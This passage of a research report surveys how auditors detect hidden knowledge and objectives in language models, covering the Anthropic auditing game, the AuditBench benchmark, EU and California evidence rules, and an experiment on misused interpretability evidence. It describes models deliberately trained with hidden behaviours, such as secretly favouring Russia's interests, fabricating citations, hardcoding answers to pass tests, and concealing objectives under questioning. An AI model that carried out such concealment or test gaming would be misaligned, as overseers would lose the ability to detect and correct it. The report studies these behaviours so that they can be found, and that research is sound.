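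Team 4 lacked both the model's internals and its training data, so its failure does not by itself show that auditors need access to the internals. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It learned from conversations that the model often mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and could then search the data for such terms. Comparing the two teams gives better evidence for the value of training data than of activations, although the teams also differed in size and experience.

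Marks and colleagues later tested whether semantic search, a simpler tool that finds documents similar in meaning to a query, could have replaced the features. They entered the prompts the teams had used. For some prompts the search found the same documents, so it could have reproduced team 1's solution, but for others it failed where features succeeded. Semantic search also requires an auditor to know roughly what to search for, whereas team 1's sentence mentioned only "concerning behaviors" in general.

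In this audit, the teams used features largely to find training documents that stated the relevant knowledge openly, then learned it by reading them. Evidence that the model acted on this knowledge came from the researchers' earlier tests of the five unrewarded faults, not from the features. A developer who has the training data can repeat this approach. An outside auditor who has only the weights could still see which features fire, but would need other text to interpret them.

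### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to compare methods reliably. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B and had an AI agent audit them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour was trained into four models, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and either a weaker or a stronger method to stop the model from confessing.

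The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in most of them. It audited each model 16 times per configuration. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. An agent could sometimes succeed under this rule by listing ten common faults without examining the model, so the differences between configurations matter more than the raw success rates.

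| Tool in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

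The sparse autoencoder provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. The tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token, leaving out positions where the features had no common theme. The autoencoder was a public one made for the original Llama, before the hidden behaviours were trained in. It can show which existing features the new training activates, but it may have no feature for the behaviour itself. In the Anthropic audit, by contrast, the teams could train their own autoencoders beforehand.

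Tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest models. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with these five tools and 40.2% without them. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A benchmark limited to the easiest models would have made the tools look useful in general.

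In one case, features seemed to make a clear difference. An agent that relied on conversation detected a model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16. If the features had no effect, chance would divide the nine successes at least this strongly in their favour only about once in 130 times. This evidence is weaker because the researchers picked the example from 56 models, but the agent's questions did follow from the features it saw. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the methods that used a helper model found it in 15.

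Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating.

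They give three reasons for the gap. Agents underuse some tools or use them in ways that reveal nothing new. False leads also take time away from better approaches, and agents that read another auditor's results questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't. Finally, it is easier to recognize that evidence fits a hypothesis than to think of the hypothesis. The last two problems are especially likely with feature lists because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note in a blog post about the benchmark, an agent has to pick out the relevant features without knowing what to look for.

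The gap affects how to interpret other results for features. The auditor in the study by Cywiński and colleagues knew that the secret was a word or the user's gender, so it only had to match the evidence to a known kind of answer. Testing whether an output *contains* the answer is even easier, because the judge knows the hidden behaviour. Neither result measures how often an auditor would succeed without a starting hypothesis. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and was limited to 25,000 output tokens, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same features.

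### Why planted secrets may mislead

Most of this evidence comes from secrets that researchers planted in a short final stage of training. Such training can make narrow, recognizable changes to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. This made the secret easier to find in the Taboo models until the researchers added ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit for the same reason.

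Knowledge from ordinary training usually comes from more scattered sources. A medical model might learn from thousands of case reports that two drugs interact badly, even if none of the reports states the rule. There may be no single document for a feature to lead to, and the model may represent the rule through many features that each have other uses. In the Anthropic audit, by contrast, the crucial knowledge was fictional and the training documents stated it explicitly. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data.

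Planting a secret can also make it harder to find. Researchers train these models specifically to withstand questioning, which developers wouldn't normally do for knowledge of drug interactions. A public autoencoder may also lack features for a secret the model learned after its original training, whereas knowledge from that training could have influenced the autoencoder's dictionary.

Methods do not always transfer from planted secrets to natural ones. Having the model write the user's next message was among the best methods for planted secrets, with a success rate of over 90%, but it made the censored Qwen models less honest than ordinary questioning did. An auditor who chose the method for that success rate would have been misled. Part of the reason is specific to Qwen, as the smaller model tended to stop after a few words and the larger one often went on to write its usual censored answer.

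The viral features in Nucleotide Transformer are the clearest example here of features exposing something nobody had planted. The researchers could confirm the finding because the contamination left recognizable DNA in a public database. Hidden knowledge that nobody planted is harder to verify in language models. Casademunt and colleagues had to infer what Qwen knew from the facts it sometimes stated, so a fact it never stated might be either hidden or unknown to the model.

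Researchers could make a planted test more realistic by scattering many indirect clues to the secret through a model's original training data, without stating it in any document. They would still know the secret, and they could train a matching model without the clues as a control. They could then measure how often auditors find the secret with features, with probes and with conversation alone, and how often each method falsely reports it in the control model.

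## Features as evidence for auditors and regulators

A developer who tells a regulator that a model lacks dangerous biological knowledge could support the claim with test results, evidence from the model's activations, or both. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires evidence from activations. The EU rules allow it, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to collect it directly.

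### What the EU rules require

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety code say they assumed these duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. Most specialised models of proteins, genes or diseases are therefore probably outside these rules.

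Developers can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). It names four risks that they must always consider: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Reading features isn't among them, but the list is open-ended.

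An appendix to the code requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and raw outputs, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive relevant training data, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if a search finds no qualified evaluators. Separate provisions give outside evaluators free access after release, but only to the model's versions and written reasoning, not to its activations.

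The code also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, meaning that results must be accurate within the test, apply outside it, and come out the same when others repeat the work. Suggested ways of showing internal validity include controlling for confounding variables, keeping test data out of training and repeating the evaluation under different conditions. A developer who labelled a feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly and never tested the label on other inputs would struggle to meet these standards.

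Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

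The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks earlier, specifies what the access may include. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It may also ask for every level of access the developer's employees have.

With the weights, the Commission's experts could record activations and train their own autoencoder. Permission to modify the system state would presumably allow ablation and steering. The regulation's list of possible forms of access doesn't mention training data, which matters because features in the Anthropic audit were useful largely for finding training documents. But the list is open-ended, and the AI Office can separately demand information, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes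 as the foundation of enforcement.

### What California requires

SB 53's main disclosure duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The section doesn't prescribe any evaluation method or give outsiders a right of access.

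Developers may include these summaries in a system card, the document that companies often release with a new model. A system card could therefore cite a feature as evidence without a baseline and still contain everything the section requires. Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety reports often omit such baselines.

The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. It sets no standard for the evidence behind a statement. Suppose a search found no feature for making a certain toxin, and the developer wrote on that basis that its model lacks knowledge of how to make it. That inference would be weak, but whether it was unreasonable in the legal sense would depend on the case.

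### The access that outside auditors get

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time. They add that the EU code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify what this means in practice.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the access that four evaluators typically have under voluntary agreements with leading developers. METR runs behavioural tests under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research does the same with the help of some documentation. FAR.AI has additional access for particular projects, and the UK AI Security Institute sometimes gets access close to the weights. None of the four routinely publishes reproducible internal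 evidence that bears on a specific regulatory claim.

Anyone can read the activations of a model with public weights, which is why so much of the independent research on features uses Gemma, Llama, Pythia and ESM-2. An outside auditor of a closed model would normally have to rely on the developer's autoencoder and the developer's account of the results.

### The argument that behavioural tests are not enough

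Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators increasingly want evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. These tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within a limit, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same results as a model without one. For the same reason, they can't rule out that a model is concealing what it knows about a pathogen.

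Probability theory makes the argument precise. When a model passes a test, the odds that it has a hidden objective change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass, given a hidden objective) / P(pass, given none)

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden objective, that 98% of these conceal it well enough to pass a behavioral test, and that all other models pass. Passing lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective only from 5% to 4.9%. Passing a test of the model's internals would instead lower it from 5% to 0.3%, if that test caught 95% of the models with hidden objectives and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. If the internal test caught only 20%, the probability after passing would be 4.1%.

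The case for internal evidence depends on how often it detects the problem. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers who tested the probes knew which responses were deceptive. A catch rate is much harder to estimate for undiscovered objectives that arise in ordinary training.

Seth and Sankarapu classified 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by how much access to a model their accepted evidence assumes. The "audit gap" is their term for the difference between that access and what independent auditors have. The classification is partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four entries against the legal texts. They list the EU code as assuming behavioural access alone, although its appendix mentions activations and gradients. The paper appeared in May 2026, before the Commission's regulation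 on access. The gap is now narrower for the Commission than the paper suggests, but not necessarily for other auditors.

### Whether internal evidence can fill the gap

One reply is that interpretability is too immature for this role. Seth and Sankarapu largely accept this, and they don't propose features as evidence. They note that autoencoders have done worse than probes on practical tasks and that steering with features can be fragile. Their proposal is a voluntary pilot that combines three other kinds of evidence:

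- a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour in question, such as refusing to help make a bioweapon, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out cases
- activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input to find the components that the behaviour depends on
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training and not before

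An independent auditor would reproduce all three on secure hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models.

The pilot covers only claims that an auditor can check on held-out examples, such as that a model reliably refuses a certain kind of request. It could show that a refusal has a stable internal basis, which would be useful. But the claims that motivate the pilot are that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, and an auditor can't verify those on held-out examples.

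Seth and Sankarapu also consider the objection that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. A probe can give the same result every time and still track something irrelevant. They answer that agreement among three methods is more convincing than any one result. This is true if the methods fail for different reasons, but the same accidental cue could distort both a probe and a patching experiment that use the same prompts.

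A year earlier, *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), which shares two authors with the paper, was more optimistic. It argued that interpretability could supply verifiable causal evidence for auditors, certifiers and insurers. It also warned of "explanation theater", in which a compelling explanation of a model's internals fails under scrutiny but still gives an auditor false confidence.

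The AuditBench results support the cautious view. Internal tools failed to help on the models that were hardest to question, where auditors most need something to supplement behavioural tests. One team in the Anthropic audit succeeded without autoencoders, although Seth and Sankarapu cite that audit as a success for interpretability.

### An experiment with irrelevant evidence

Even valid internal evidence is useful only if an auditor can tell what it supports. Seunghyun Yoo tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (July 2026), using a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. In each of 60 cases, the auditor received a passage from an AI law or policy and had to report the main issues, such as who must do what, and cite evidence for each finding. The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage.

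Yoo held the passages and instructions fixed and varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports. In one condition the auditor had only the passage, and in another it also had surface evidence, meaning the sentences with the most words such as "risk" and "compliance". Five conditions each added one kind of internal evidence: features with labels that people had revised, features with raw automatic labels, tokens from the logit lens, effects of steering, or short written guesses about what the activations meant. The other three conditions added a package of all these kinds except the raw labels, the same package with the surface evidence, or a package of internal evidence from the wrong case.

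Five reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any report, then gave scores from 1 to 5 to all 60 reports in each of four conditions. The grounding score measures whether a report ties its claims to specific words in the passage. The misuse score measures whether a report overinterprets internal evidence or relies on irrelevant evidence, so a lower score is better.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
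|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When internal evidence replaced surface evidence, the auditor's citations rose from 3.87 to 10.13 per report, but grounding fell from 4.52 to 3.25. When the auditor had both, grounding was almost the same as with surface evidence alone, and usefulness was slightly higher. The drop in grounding could therefore come from losing the highlighted sentences, from the distraction of the internal evidence, or from both. Reviewers didn't score reports written from the passage alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

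The clearest warning comes from the wrong-case condition, in which the auditor cited 95.9% of the feature entries even though they described a different passage. When the entries belonged to the right passage, it cited 93.2%. Judging by the published counts, there were only 73 feature entries across the 60 cases, so these percentages correspond to 70 and 68 citations. By contrast, the auditor cited only about a third of the logit-lens entries from the right case. Yoo's explanation is that readable labels such as "transparency" or "accountability" fit almost any policy document.

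Of the 60 wrong-case reports, 39 were largely correct but seriously misused the evidence, scoring at least 4 on both correctness and misuse. Only three of the 39 warned that evidence was weak. Someone who checked only the conclusions could have approved these reports, because the auditor had found the right answer in the passage and cited irrelevant evidence for it. The wrong evidence still reduced correctness, which was lower than with surface evidence in 54 of the 60 cases.

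The misuse scores are less informative than the citations because they largely reflect which package the auditor received. All 60 reports with surface evidence scored 1, as expected when there was no internal evidence to misuse, and all 60 wrong-case reports scored 5.

Label quality may also matter. In a smaller review of 20 cases, reports based on features with human-revised labels scored 3.15 for grounding, compared with 1.25 for reports based on raw automatic labels. The raw labels also came with less context, so the revision may not explain the whole difference.

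In a separate experiment, Yoo used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to simple policy questions. For questions about how binding a rule is, patching at layers 7 and 8 restored 20% and 14% of the difference between the right and wrong answers, above a threshold of 9%. The effect appeared only at the last token of the prompt and disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. Questions about who has authority showed no effect above the threshold. There was therefore little causal evidence for the broad labels that the auditor cited so readily.

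Yoo didn't test human auditors or a stronger language model, and either might have noticed that the evidence belonged to another case. Internal evidence also had little chance to help in this task, because the answers were in the passage. In an audit of what a model knows, the activations may contain information that the auditor can't get elsewhere. But the auditor would have no passage to check the evidence against, so irrelevant evidence could be harder to spot.

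### What a feature-based claim should disclose

A developer that bases a claim about a model's knowledge on features should give an auditor enough information to test each step of the inference. The EU code's standards of validity and reproducibility are a good starting point, and imply at least five disclosures:

- The autoencoder's training data and settings. These include the source and amount of text, the layer, the dictionary size, the number of active features and the results of repeated training runs. An auditor needs them to judge whether a feature reflects the model or the text, and whether a missing feature could be due to the dictionary.
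- Baselines. The developer should run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and on an autoencoder with frozen parts. It should also report how well a probe does, and what someone could conclude from the model's answers alone.
- Tests of the label on held-out data. Precision and recall should cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and the developer should state how many features it searched. The code already asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random examples of a feature's activations would similarly be more informative than a selection of its strongest ones.
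- Interventions. If the claim is that the model uses the feature, the developer should ablate it within its normal range and compare the effect with that of equally large changes to other active features. It should also say whether it added the reconstruction error back.
- Reconstruction error in the domain. The developer should report explained variance and the change in loss on text from the domain, especially on the tokens that carry the answer, and test whether a probe can find the concept in the error.

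An auditor could repeat these checks if given the autoencoder and the test code. If a language model helps write the audit, the auditor can also rerun the model with evidence from the wrong case, as Yoo did, and see whether its conclusions or confidence change.

A developer who claims that a model lacks some knowledge must also disclose how often its search method finds that knowledge in models that have it. The developer could measure this by running the same search on models known to have the knowledge, including some trained to conceal it.
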